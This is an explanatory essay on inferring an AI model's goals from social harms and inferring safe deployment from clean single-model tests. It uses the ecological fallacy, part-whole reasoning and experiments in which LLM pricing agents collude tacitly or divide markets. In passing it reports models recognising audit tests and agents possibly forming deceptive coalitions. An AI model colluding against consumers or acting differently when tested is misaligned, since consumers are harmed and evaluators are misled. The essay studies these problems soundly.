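# Inferring a model's goals from social harms, and a safe deployment from clean tests

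## What the two inferences are

Arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence often move between two levels. The lower level is how a single AI model behaves, and the upper level is the setting where many people use that model, such as a company, a market or a country. The harm-to-goal inference goes down, from a harm in society to a claim about the model's goals. The test-to-deployment inference goes up, from one model's good behaviour in tests to the claim that its wide use will be safe. Either inference can be correct, but each depends on premises that people rarely write down.

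### The basic terms

A model is one trained set of weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that then determine the program's output for a given input. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that definitions often blur the line between a model and an AI system. They propose that a system is the model plus the components around it, including the user interface. Courts already have to draw this line. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It put the fault with the application's developer and not with the underlying model, because components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

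A developer can run many copies of a model at once. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own instructions, tools and context (roughly, the text it has received so far). In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and they ask whether the law should treat the copies as one agent or seventeen. They propose counting agents by their goals, so that copies working toward a shared goal count as one agent and copies with rival goals count as several. They admit that this is hard to apply because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

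"Goal" is the hardest of the terms to define. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a goal a summary description of what something is attempting to achieve. A driver who sees a person walk straight up to a crossing infers that the person means to cross, and this predicts the next few seconds far better than a study of leg movements would. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum about how to investigate a model's bad actions, similarly defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does, and usefully adds that it does so across a variety of contexts. A model with a goal of keeping prices high should therefore show it in more than one market and under more than one set of instructions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a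 measurement of it shows only how well some formal description fits the system. Defining a goal as a summary description survives this objection fairly well, since a description that fits across many contexts still makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "deployment" in its glossary as the act of putting a system into operation, and has a separate term for the setting in which the system then works. The setting matters for the two inferences, so here "deployment" means the model in use together with its users, operators, tools, rules and any other AI systems it meets. An aggregate harm is one that becomes visible only across many uses or a whole society, such as higher prices in a market, which no single sale reveals. A single-model evaluation is a test in which researchers examine one instance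 at a time, without the other copies that will surround it later.

### A hundred sellers and one pricing model

Suppose a hundred sellers of kitchen appliances on one online marketplace rent the same pricing agent, and every copy runs on the same model. Each seller has its own instance, which has access to that seller's costs and stock and the other ninety-nine sellers' prices, and has instructions to maximize that seller's profit.

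Before release, the developer tested the model for price-fixing. Testers put one instance in a simulated market where a rival proposed that they raise prices together. They ran several thousand versions, some with the offer made openly and some with it hidden in a question about shipping. The instance refused every time. A year after the sellers switch to the agent, prices on the marketplace are 12 per cent higher. Wholesale costs have barely changed, and the logs contain no messages between instances.

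One person looks at this market and concludes that the model wants to collude, while another remembers the clean tests and concludes that the market is safe.

### The two arguments

Written out in full, the first observer's reasoning is a harm-to-goal inference:

1. Prices have risen in a market where copies of this model set them, and buyers are worse off.
2. Unstated: the copies' pricing caused the rise.
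3. Unstated: copies that cause such a rise do so because they aim at it, and no other explanation is nearly as likely.
4. Unstated: the aim belongs to the model itself, and does not come from the sellers' instructions or the rules of the marketplace.
5. Therefore the model wants to collude.

To judge premise 2, economists would want to know what happened to demand. The inference depends most on premise 3. Each instance may have worked out on its own that its ninety-nine rivals will match any price cut within the hour, so a cut gains nothing. Prices could then stay high without any copy aiming for a high market price, a possibility researchers have explored in experiments with AI pricing agents. For premise 4, the difference between a model and an instance matters. All hundred copies have an instruction to maximise profit, and if that instruction explains the prices, the weights may contain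 nothing that should be called a wish to collude.

The second observer's reasoning is a test-to-deployment inference:

1. In tests, a single copy of the model refused every offer to fix prices.
2. Unstated: a copy behaves in use as it behaved in the tests.
3. So the model has no disposition to fix prices.
4. Unstated: if no copy has a disposition to fix prices, a market run by a hundred copies will not end up with prices that harm buyers.
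5. Therefore the market is safe.

The two observers disagree about almost everything, but both assume that a market can be bad only if the model is bad. The first observer therefore concludes from a bad market that the model is bad, while the second concludes from a good model that the market cannot be bad. Both inferences use the same conditional, since "if the market is bad, the model is bad" is logically equivalent to "if the model is not bad, the market is not bad". Anyone who rejects one inference because wholes can differ from their parts should therefore be suspicious of the other too. The first inference is also related to what statisticians call the ecological fallacy, the assumption that a relation found between groups also holds between the individuals in them.

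Both observers assume that a bad market needs a bad model, so each has to explain away either the clean tests or the rise in prices. The first has to say that the model hid its goal from the testers, and the second that something else, such as a fashion for home baking, pushed up the prices. Either explanation could be true, but someone who drops the assumption needs neither and can accept both facts as they stand.

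### Two senses of "misaligned"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "misaligned", which AI researchers apply to a model that does not act in accordance with human intentions or values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates two uses of the word. In the first, a model is misaligned when its behaviour or objectives depart from a target that someone fixed in advance, such as its developer's intentions, whether or not any harm follows. In the second, a model is misaligned because its behaviour has bad consequences for individuals or for society. Common definitions often combine the two. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical study of arguments for AI catastrophe, finds that these definitions share the idea of goals or behaviours that are "unintended or undesirable", a phrase that joins two quite different claims.

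A system can be misaligned in one sense but not the other. A model can do exactly what its developer intended and still contribute to a harm, by accident or through effects outside the model. It can also depart from the intention without hurting anyone. Großmann therefore argues that harmful outcomes cannot by themselves establish that a system was misaligned in the first sense. He also worries about testability. Nobody can observe intentions directly, and if no one wrote down the relevant intention before the outcome, almost any harm can later count as "unintended". Misalignment can then be used to explain every failure after the fact, but not to predict any. He draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges an act by what a person could have known at the time. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000. The system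 is aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the day. If Transformers cause severe harm decades later, a purely consequence-based test would reclassify the system as misaligned long after it had finished its work.

The second sense is useful because people outside the laboratories mostly care about consequences. But an argument goes wrong when it switches from one sense to the other. Suppose the first observer says that the pricing model is misaligned and means only that buyers are worse off. Given premise 2, this is true almost by definition. If the observer then adds that a misaligned model will also scheme against its developer, they have switched to the first sense, but their evidence supports only the second. The second observer can make the reverse mistake if they start from "aligned", meaning that the model refused as its developer intended, and conclude that it is "aligned", meaning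 harmless.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell holds that social media AI is already misaligned with humanity, for example through the spread of disinformation, a view that *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) calls "bold yet compelling". This is at least plausible as a claim about consequences, but it is little evidence of whether the algorithms depart from what the platforms built them to do, which may simply have been to hold people's attention.

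It is clearer to keep the word for the first sense and narrow it further. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action misalignment if the AI system knew that the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. Developers and users can want different things, so the definition should include the developer's intent too. It then gives the first observer something definite to prove. A pricing instance that matches its rivals' prices without representing the effect on buyers anywhere has at worst made a mistake.

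### Aligned with the operator, or with everyone affected

Fixing a target in advance also requires deciding whose goals it reflects. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account everyone the system affects. The difference lies in externalities, which are effects on other people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated.

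*Aligned with Whom?* illustrates the distinction with two examples. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data because he wants the program to be free of racial bias. The program picks up race anyway from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and carries on. Direct alignment succeeds in this case, but social alignment fails. The paper later changes the example so that the polarisation dismays Mark. This version is a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal. The algorithm and the polarisation are the same in both versions and only Mark's wishes differ, so an observer who sees only the polarisation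 cannot tell whether direct alignment failed.

In the appliance market, each copy seems to serve its seller well, so direct alignment holds for a hundred operators, while buyers pay higher prices. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, but note that in practice these can be different parties, as they are in this market. The developer wanted no price-fixing, while a seller might be content with a 12 per cent rise and not ask how it happened. Korinek and Balwit's examples also concern one system with one large effect. None of the hundred copies does noticeable harm alone, so it is hard to say which of them is socially misaligned.

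Kierans and colleagues deal with this by treating misalignment as a property of a population. They define it as the probability that two agents drawn at random, human or artificial, hold incompatible goals in some area. If the area is the level of appliance prices, and the hundred sellers and the hundred copies all favour higher prices, misalignment in that population is zero. If two hundred buyers who favour lower prices are added, the probability of drawing one agent from each side is 2 × 200 × 200 / (400 × 399), or about 0.50, even though the AI model's weights haven't changed. The measure takes goals as given, so it can't help discover them, but it does show that we can't say whether a model is misaligned without specifying with whom.

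### Where the second inference changes level

The test-to-deployment inference contains two steps, and critics who attack "the tests" often have only one of them in mind.

The step from test results to the model's dispositions (premises 1 to 3) concerns only the single model. It can fail because the tests are too few. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own behaviour, notes that behavioural evaluations cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet. Asking the model how it would behave in the other settings works poorly. The study found that models have a general theory of how AI systems behave but little specific knowledge of themselves. The step can also fail because the model recognises the test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found signs of this in some of its own audit runs and says that simulated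 deployments never perfectly replicate real ones. More tests and more realistic ones help with both problems.

They help much less with the step from dispositions to the deployment (premises 4 and 5), where the argument moves from individual models to groups of them. Großmann objects to this step. He argues that if a model's alignment is supposed to justify its deployment, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems, and that if researchers need a separate notion of alignment for the group, aligning each model does not guarantee it. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a manifesto for the study of interacting agents, suggests that agents that avoid deceptive coalitions when researchers test them alone may form them inside certain communication networks. This is a hypothesis that needs to be tested by experiment. But researchers have given this step far less attention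 than the other one. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, remark that most safety research considers only individual models. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work that connects AI safety with AI ethics, found only six papers on the theme that individual safety does not establish collective safety, which made it the rarest theme in the review.

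Suppose the developer of the pricing model had unlimited time to test a copy, and it refused every conceivable offer to fix prices. That would establish premise 2 beyond reasonable doubt but leave premise 4 as open as before, because a copy that refuses every offer to collude could still never be the first to cut its price. To settle premise 4, the developer would need to know how a copy responds to each pattern of prices from its rivals, and then work out where prices go when a hundred copies respond to one another.

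## What statistics and logic say about groups and their members

Social scientists had to reason from groups to individuals long before there were AI models. Governments often publish figures for places rather than individuals. For example, a researcher may know what share of each state's residents were born abroad and what share cannot read, and want to know whether these are the same residents.

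### Robinson's census figures

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson used the 1930 US census to compare correlations among individuals with correlations among states. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9 per cent of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1 per cent of the native-born. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive for individuals, though weak, at 0.118. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that there is no linear relation.) Robinson then correlated each state's percentage of foreign-born residents with its percentage of illiterate residents and got −0.526. With the census's nine large regions in place of the states, he got −0.619. Someone who had only the regional figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues found that Robinson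 had used the wrong data for the states. They corrected that figure to −0.46, which is still negative.

The signs differ because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. An invented example with two states of equal size shows how this works:

| | Foreign-born share of residents | Illiterate among foreign-born | Illiterate among native-born | Illiterate overall |
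|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 20% | 8% | 1% | 2.4% |
| State 2 | 2% | 13% | 6% | 6.1% |

In both states the foreign-born are more often illiterate than the native-born. Across the two states together, 8.5 per cent of the foreign-born and 3.8 per cent of the native-born are illiterate. But the state with ten times as many immigrants has much less illiteracy, because most of its population is native-born and few of those natives are illiterate.

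Robinson gives the general relation in one equation:

r_e = (r − r_w √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²)) / (η_X η_Y)

Here r_e is the correlation between areas, r is the correlation between individuals in the whole population, and r_w is the average correlation between individuals in the same area. The two η terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly each variable clusters by area. If r is positive, r_e can be negative only when r_w is larger than r, because the square roots are less than 1. Robinson also writes that correlations are never larger inside areas than in the whole population, but his own figures for immigrants contradict this.

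The result also depends on how a researcher draws the areas. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for regions. Likewise, the correlation between the use of an AI model and some harm could be quite different depending on whether it is calculated across companies, industries or countries, even though the model did the same things.

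Anyone who read Robinson's regional figures as facts about immigrants would commit the ecological fallacy, which the sociologist Hanan Selvin named in 1958. "Ecological" refers to the environments, such as counties, that the figures describe.

### The same mistake in the other direction

*Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a guide for researchers who work with several levels of data, pairs this mistake with the atomistic fallacy, in which a researcher finds an association between two variables among individuals and wrongly infers that it holds among groups or organisations. The 2004 US presidential election, which Andrew Gelman and colleagues discuss in *Red State, Blue State, Rich State, Poor State* (2008), is an example. George W. Bush won 62 per cent of voters with incomes over $200,000 but 36 per cent of those with $15,000 or less. Yet he won the fifteen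 poorest states, and John Kerry won nine of the eleven richest.

Researchers have worried less about this mistake. According to *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, decades of warnings about the ecological fallacy have encouraged epidemiologists to believe that associations found in data on individuals are inherently closer to the truth. This is reasonable for some questions. For example, asbestos in a neighbourhood can only cause disease in people who were exposed to it. But some causes are properties of the group. A later reanalysis of Robinson's census data found that the racial and immigrant makeup of the states could not account for how much illiteracy varied between them. It also considered whether a state had laws segregating its schools, which is a property of the state rather than of any resident. In AI, the same preference for individual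 data could lead someone to trust clean tests of single models over signs of harm across a whole market.

### Division and composition

Logicians call errors of this kind the fallacies of composition and division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates them with a team of investigators. The fallacy of composition is to infer that the team is excellent because every member is an excellent researcher, since the members may be unable to work together. The fallacy of division is to infer that every member is an excellent researcher because the team is excellent, since some essential members may do administrative work. The names come from Aristotle, although *The fallacies of composition and division in Aristotle* argues that he used them for something different.

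Many inferences between parts and wholes are valid. If a chair is white, its legs are white. In *The fallacies of composition and division*, Van Eemeren and Grootendorst conclude that a property transfers only if it is absolute and independent of structure. A property is absolute if one can tell whether a thing has it without a standard for things of that kind. "White" is absolute but "heavy" is relative, and a heavy chair can have a light lining. A property is independent of structure if it does not depend on how the parts fit together. Being poisonous fails this test, since sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but together make table salt. Similarly, a cabinet of resolute ministers can be irresolute if they want different things.

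"Safe" fails both tests, because people hold a single chatbot and a national payment system to different standards of safety, and the safety of a payment system depends on how its parts connect. An inference about safety can still be right, and an irresolute cabinet may still be some evidence of irresolute ministers. But the form of such arguments cannot guarantee their conclusions, so the arguer has to give a reason why the property transfers in the case at hand.

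The statistical fallacies are narrower than the logical ones. Robinson's problem concerns a relation between two variables across many groups, and it arises from missing data. The state totals show how many residents were foreign-born and how many were illiterate, but not how many were both. Counting the people who were both solves the problem. The fallacy of division concerns a single property of a single whole, and more data of the same sort may not help, because the property may belong to the arrangement of the parts and not to any one of them. For example, a complete file on each minister would not show that the cabinet is irresolute unless it also recorded where the ministers disagree.

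If someone compares fifty markets and finds higher prices where more sellers use a certain AI model, they risk the ecological fallacy by concluding that those sellers charge more than their rivals. If they look at one market with high prices and conclude that each copy of the model in it is collusive, they risk the fallacy of division.

### What group totals still reveal

Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot substitute for correlations between individuals. But group data limit what can be true of the members. In 1953 the sociologists Duncan and Davis showed how to calculate these limits without any assumptions, a technique now called the method of bounds. Tam Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, reproduce Duncan and Davis's example of employed women in Chicago in 1940. There were 33,674 women in domestic service and only 27,601 nonwhite women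 in any job, so at least 6,073 of the domestic workers must have been white. The totals therefore show that between 1.6 and 8.8 per cent of white working women were in domestic service, but they allow anything from 0 to 100 per cent for nonwhite working women.

The method works the same way for AI models. Suppose that out of 100 deployments, 60 use model A, 40 use something else, and 50 show some harm, but nobody has recorded which of those 50 use model A.

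- **Upper limit:** model A's rate is highest if all 50 harmful deployments use model A. The rate is then 50/60, or 83.3 per cent.
- **Lower limit:** model A's rate is lowest if as many harmful deployments as possible use something else. Only 40 deployments do, so at least 10 of the 50 must use model A, and the rate is 10/60, or 16.7 per cent.

In general, if a is the share of deployments that use the model, h is the share that show the harm, and x is the model's own rate of harm, then

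max(0, (h − (1 − a)) / a) ≤ x ≤ min(1, h / a)

This range is wide. At the upper limit none of the other deployments show the harm, and at the lower limit all of them do. So we can't tell from the totals whether model A does better or worse than its competitors, which is what people would most like to know.

The range of possible rates narrows as a model's market share grows. If 95 per cent of deployments used model A and half of all deployments showed the harm, A's rate would be between 47.4 and 52.6 per cent. At a share of 100 per cent, its rate would be exactly 50 per cent, but there would be no other model to compare it with. It is therefore easy to learn a dominant model's rate of harm from totals, but it can be very hard to tell from them how much the model contributes to that harm.

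Breaking the totals down helps more. Suppose the 100 deployments are split evenly between two industries:

| | Deployments | Using model A | Showing the harm | Harmful deployments that use model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry 1 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 to 40 |
| Industry 2 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 50 | 35 to 50 |

Model A's overall rate must now be at least 35/60, or 58.3 per cent, while the rate for the other deployments can be at most 15/40, or 37.5 per cent. We still haven't examined any deployment, but we know that the harm is more common where people use model A. We don't know that model A is the reason. All five of the other deployments in industry 1 might show the harm too, in which case the industry could explain the difference.

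Narrowing a range to a single number requires an assumption. The statistician Leo Goodman described an assumption of constancy, under which members of a group behave alike wherever they live. Tam Cho and Manski apply it to two invented voting precincts and estimate that 19 per cent of Black voters and 78 per cent of white voters chose the Democrat. They then assume the opposite, that everyone within a precinct votes alike whatever their race, and the Democrat's share among both groups becomes 60 per cent in one precinct and 51 per cent in the other. Both answers fit the precinct totals equally well. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* takes a middle course by letting a group's behaviour vary linearly with its surroundings, and derives bounds instead of a single estimate.

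For AI, Goodman's assumption would be that a model causes harm at the same rate in every company that uses it. The opposite assumption is that the rate depends only on the company. People who argue about AI harms often seem to assume one or the other without checking.

### When a whole is the sum of its parts

Inferring a group's property from its members' properties is safe when the group's property is just the members' properties combined. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls such a property aggregative and gives four conditions for it in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006). The table applies these conditions to the total number of errors that copies of a model make while translating separate documents, and to the price of a product in one market.

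| Condition | Total errors | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged | Holds: it doesn't matter which copy gets which document | Fails: the price can depend on which sellers see which rivals' prices |
| Adding or removing parts changes only the amount | Holds: more documents bring more errors | Fails: a second seller turns a monopoly into a competitive market |
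| Splitting the whole and putting it back together leaves the property unchanged | Holds: two offices' totals add up to the overall total | Fails: two separate markets have two prices, and neither need match the original |
| The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property | Holds if no copy uses another's work | Fails: each seller responds to the others |

Few properties meet all four conditions under every way of dividing up a system. Mass does, but volume doesn't, because salt and water take up less room once the salt has dissolved. "Sum" is slightly loose here, because aggregative properties can also combine by multiplication. Amplifiers connected in a row multiply a signal, and Wimsatt counts their total amplification as aggregative in the ideal case because their order makes no difference. He adds that this holds only while the amplifiers stay in a row. People tend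 to overlook such restrictions, and he thinks most apparent examples of aggregation depend on them.

The count of translation errors has a restriction of this kind. If one copy translates a contract and a second copy summarises the translation, a single mistake can become two, or the second copy may correct it. The total then depends on which copies read each other's work. Multiplying one copy's error rate by the number of copies would give the right total while the copies worked separately, but could be badly wrong once they started using each other's work.

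A property that fails the conditions can still be explained. Wimsatt's example is an electronic oscillator built from a coil, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source. None of these parts oscillates alone, but circuit theory predicts the oscillator's frequency from the properties of the parts and how they are connected. Similarly, a good enough theory of how sellers respond to one another would, in principle, predict market prices.

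### Harms and goals are different variables

Robinson's case is simpler than the harm-to-goal inference because it involves the same property, illiteracy, at both levels. A state's illiteracy rate is the number of illiterate residents divided by the population. The harm-to-goal inference starts from a harm in a group and ends with a goal in a model, so it changes the property as well as the level.

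The method of bounds works well for the change of level, from "half of all deployments show the harm" to "at least a sixth of model A's deployments show it". No arithmetic on totals can justify the change of property, from "this deployment shows the harm" to "the model in it was aiming at the harm". Even if all of model A's deployments showed the harm, the share in which the model aimed at it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Similarly, even a 1930 census detailed enough to show exactly which residents were unable to read could not have shown which of them wanted to.

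Better data on where harms occur is valuable, but inferring a model's goals from those harms also requires evidence about what produces the behaviour, which economists do not collect when they track prices. The inference from clean tests to a safe deployment can have the same gap in reverse. In the pricing example, the tests measured refusals to collude, but the conclusion was about prices.

### When the members are copies

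AI models are also easier to reason about than people because many instances can be copies of the same model. In a 2005 court case over the election of Washington State's governor, the challengers assumed that illegal voters had voted the same way as their precincts. An expert witness compared this to working out the batting average of Ichiro Suzuki, a star baseball player, from that of his whole team. The judge rejected the argument as an ecological fallacy. If every player had been a copy of Suzuki, the team's average would have been an excellent guide to his.

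A group's record can be better evidence about its members when they are copies of one model than when they are different people. If you throw one coin a hundred times and get fifty heads, the coin is probably close to fair. If you throw a hundred coins once each and get fifty heads, there might be no fair coin in the set, because half could have heads on both sides and the other half tails on both sides. A human population is more like the hundred coins, while a hundred deployments of one model can be closer to the single coin. The group's record is then direct evidence about the one set of weights that all the copies share.

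How close they are depends on how much the deployments differ. Copies share a disposition, meaning a tendency to respond in a certain way to a given input, but not the inputs themselves. Goodman's assumption of constancy is therefore very plausible for a model's response to a particular input and much less plausible for its rate of harm. In the two-industry example, at least 35 of model A's 45 deployments in industry 1 show the harm (78 per cent), compared with at most 10 of 15 in industry 2 (67 per cent). The weights are identical, so the gap must come from something else, such as the instructions, the users or chance.

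Some inferences from a member to its group are also stronger when the members are copies of one model. A developer who tests one copy learns how every other copy tends to respond to the same input, whereas a psychologist who tests one person learns little about the next. Testing a single copy doesn't show how copies affect one another, so researchers have run separate experiments on teams built from one model.

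Shared weights can also make failures coincide. Suppose each of a thousand copies has a 1 per cent chance of mishandling a new tax form. If the failures are independent, about ten copies will fail, and very rarely more than twenty. If the copies share a blind spot, so that they either all fail or all succeed, there is a 99 per cent chance of no failures and a 1 per cent chance of a thousand. The expected number is ten in both cases, and the total is still the sum of the individual failures. But a tax office could probably cope with ten wrong forms a year, while a thousand on the same morning might overwhelm it.

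The number of copies matters much less for claims about AI models in general. Arbel and colleagues ask how to count copies, and for these claims the answer is fairly clear, since a thousand deployments of one model still count as one model. Those deployments may provide strong evidence about that model, but they give us only one example for judging whether models trained in a certain way tend to cause a harm.

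## From social harm to a bad goal: the argument examined

The first observer's argument about the appliance market is one case of a general argument, which needs four premises:

1. The use of AI caused the harm.
2. The model's conduct made the difference, and not the conduct of users or operators or the rules of the setting.
3. The conduct was systematic, meaning that the model tends to do the same thing in similar situations.
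4. A goal contrary to what the developer or user intended explains this conduct better than anything else does.

Even the first premise is hard to establish. *Agentic Microphysics* lists several causes that can combine to produce a pattern across many agents, including the platform's design, how similar the models are, human intervention and timing. Observing the pattern shows that it exists, but to find its cause, researchers have to change one feature at a time and see whether the pattern changes too. For example, they could hide the agents' outputs from one another or shuffle the order in which they act.

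The second premise can mislead because a harm often has several causes that produce it only in combination. High prices might require both an instruction to maximise profit and a model able to foresee a price war. It is then useful to ask whether prices would have stayed low if a different model had received the same instructions, or if the same model had received different ones. Asking whether the model or the operator "really" raised the prices is pointless, because both were needed.

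### How much a harm should change the odds

The fourth premise compares explanations, and Bayes' rule shows how much weight a harm should have in the comparison. In odds form, the rule is

P(G | H) / P(not G | H) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(H | G) / P(H | not G)]

where G is the claim that the model has a bad goal and H is the harm. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the harm is if the model has a bad goal than if it doesn't.

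Suppose we initially give a model a 5 per cent chance of having a bad goal, which is odds of 1 to 19. We then see a harm that would be 90 per cent likely if the model had a bad goal, but 60 per cent likely even if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 19 and the probability rises to about 7 per cent. If the harm had been only 5 per cent likely without a bad goal, the ratio would have been 18, giving odds of 18 to 19 and a probability of about 49 per cent.

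The formula doesn't include the size of the harm. A terrible harm that was likely to happen anyway is almost no evidence about the model's goals. Its size still matters for deciding what to do next, since a 7 per cent chance of a bad goal may be reason enough to withdraw a model that millions of people use. The 90 per cent figure doesn't matter much to the answer, since raising it to 100 per cent in the first case would only take the answer from 7 to 8 per cent. The debate should be about how likely the harm would be without a bad goal, which is also the easiest number to leave out.

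### Predictive policing

Some police forces have used software to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when such software learns from the crimes that its own patrols discover. The paper's mathematical model has one officer, two areas, and an urn of red and black balls. Each day the software draws a ball and puts it back. The officer goes to area A if the ball is red and to area B if it is black. If the officer discovers a crime there, the software adds another ball of that colour. The model favours the software by assuming that an officer who visits an area discovers crime at exactly the true rate.

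Let the chance of discovering a crime on a visit be 10 per cent in area A and 11 per cent in area B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to A about 48 per cent of the time. In the model, A's share eventually falls to zero. Whenever the urn gains a ball, the chance that it is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of red and black balls, and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. An area's chance of gaining a ball therefore depends on how many balls it already has as well as on its crime rate. More balls bring more visits, which bring more discoveries and more balls, so B's small lead keeps growing.

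If the crime rates are equal, the long-run split of the patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because reports come in from both areas wherever the officer is. With the same crime rates, the formula Ensign and colleagues derive for the long-run split gives A about 38 per cent of the patrols if reports have a tenth of the weight in the data, and about 46 per cent if they have half. The bias shrinks but doesn't disappear. To remove it, the researchers changed the data that went into the software and left the algorithm unchanged.

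A resident of area B who sees patrols arrive every day while A gets none might conclude that somebody built the software to target B. The first two premises hold, since the software does cause the concentration of patrols and choosing areas at random would prevent it. The third also holds, because with these crime rates the patrols concentrate in B every time. But the fourth fails, because the urn has nothing like a goal except to send officers where its records show crime, which is what its designers asked for. Since the concentration is certain without any bad goal, the likelihood ratio can't be greater than 1, so the patrols are no evidence of a bad goal.

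When A and B have equal crime rates, the third premise fails too. If fifty identical cities ran the same software, some would over-police A and others B, and we would not expect that from software biased against B.

A real police force has many officers, and its data is messier than an urn model's. But Lum and Isaac (2016) had already found the same kind of loop when they simulated using PredPol, a commercial product, to distribute drug policing in Oakland. PredPol used records of incidents and no demographic information. Its designers still made an error, because they wanted patrols to follow crime but built software that followed records of crime. This is a failure of direct alignment in Korinek and Balwit's terms, but it is not the pursuit of a bad goal.

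### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

An urn clearly isn't plotting anything, but it is harder to tell whether language models are, because they can reason about what their rivals will do.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. It could not send messages, and nobody told it that its rival was also an AI. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating or avoiding price wars.

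The experiment compares the firms' prices with two benchmarks, for a product that costs 1 to make. At the competitive price, 1.47, neither firm can gain in a single period by changing its own price. The monopoly price, 1.92, is what one owner of both firms would charge. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that profit came first, and the other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, and profits were close to those of a monopoly with the first. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first prompt, the average price was 1.79.

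Agents can also divide a market between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which two firms run by agents chose how much to produce of two goods over 50 rounds. Each firm could make one good for 40 and the other for 50. Again the agents could not communicate and had instructions to maximise profit. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one good, and consumers were left with about 27 per cent less surplus (the value of what they buy minus what they pay for it) than under the competitive benchmark. Neither firm returned to the market it had left, although doing so would have brought a short-run gain.

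Some specialisation makes sense when costs differ. But on this experiment's demand curve, the cheaper producer's share under competition would have been about 64 per cent, not 100, and the agents also divided the market when their costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested could divide markets, though only a few held back production at consumers' expense.

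### Whose conduct made the difference

The first premise is secure in these experiments, because the researchers built the markets and know what the competitive outcome would be. The second is much less so. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a similar pricing game with an open model from the DeepSeek-R1 family and varied what an operator would control. A patient agent had instructions to value future profits almost as much as present ones, and a short-sighted agent had instructions to consider only the present. Each result is an average of ten runs:

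| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The weights alone cannot explain the 22 per cent, because they are the same in every row and the model had no such effect with a different instruction or with three more sellers.

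The software around the model can matter as much. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared two ways of using a language model to sell identical products in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. In one, the agent saw a period-by-period record of recent prices, including its rival's, and chose a new price each period. In the other, it saw only a summary of its own results and revised its pricing every 25 or 50 periods. Consumers kept 15 per cent of the available surplus when agents of the first kind competed with each other, and 95 per cent when agents of the second kind did.

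In a second market, where the two products differed, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price cut the price rise by roughly half, and so did summarising the history, although individual runs varied a lot. They warn that hiding prices won't always help, because an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices still learned from its own sales to follow a rival that kept its prices high.

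The model still matters. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard pricing algorithms in the market for identical products, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price, so the rules of the market did not force prices up. But one of the algorithms, UCB, kept prices close to the maximum when it played against itself. UCB is a simple statistical rule that learned only from its own profits, and it is hard to believe that it wanted to collude.

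### What the agents were aiming at

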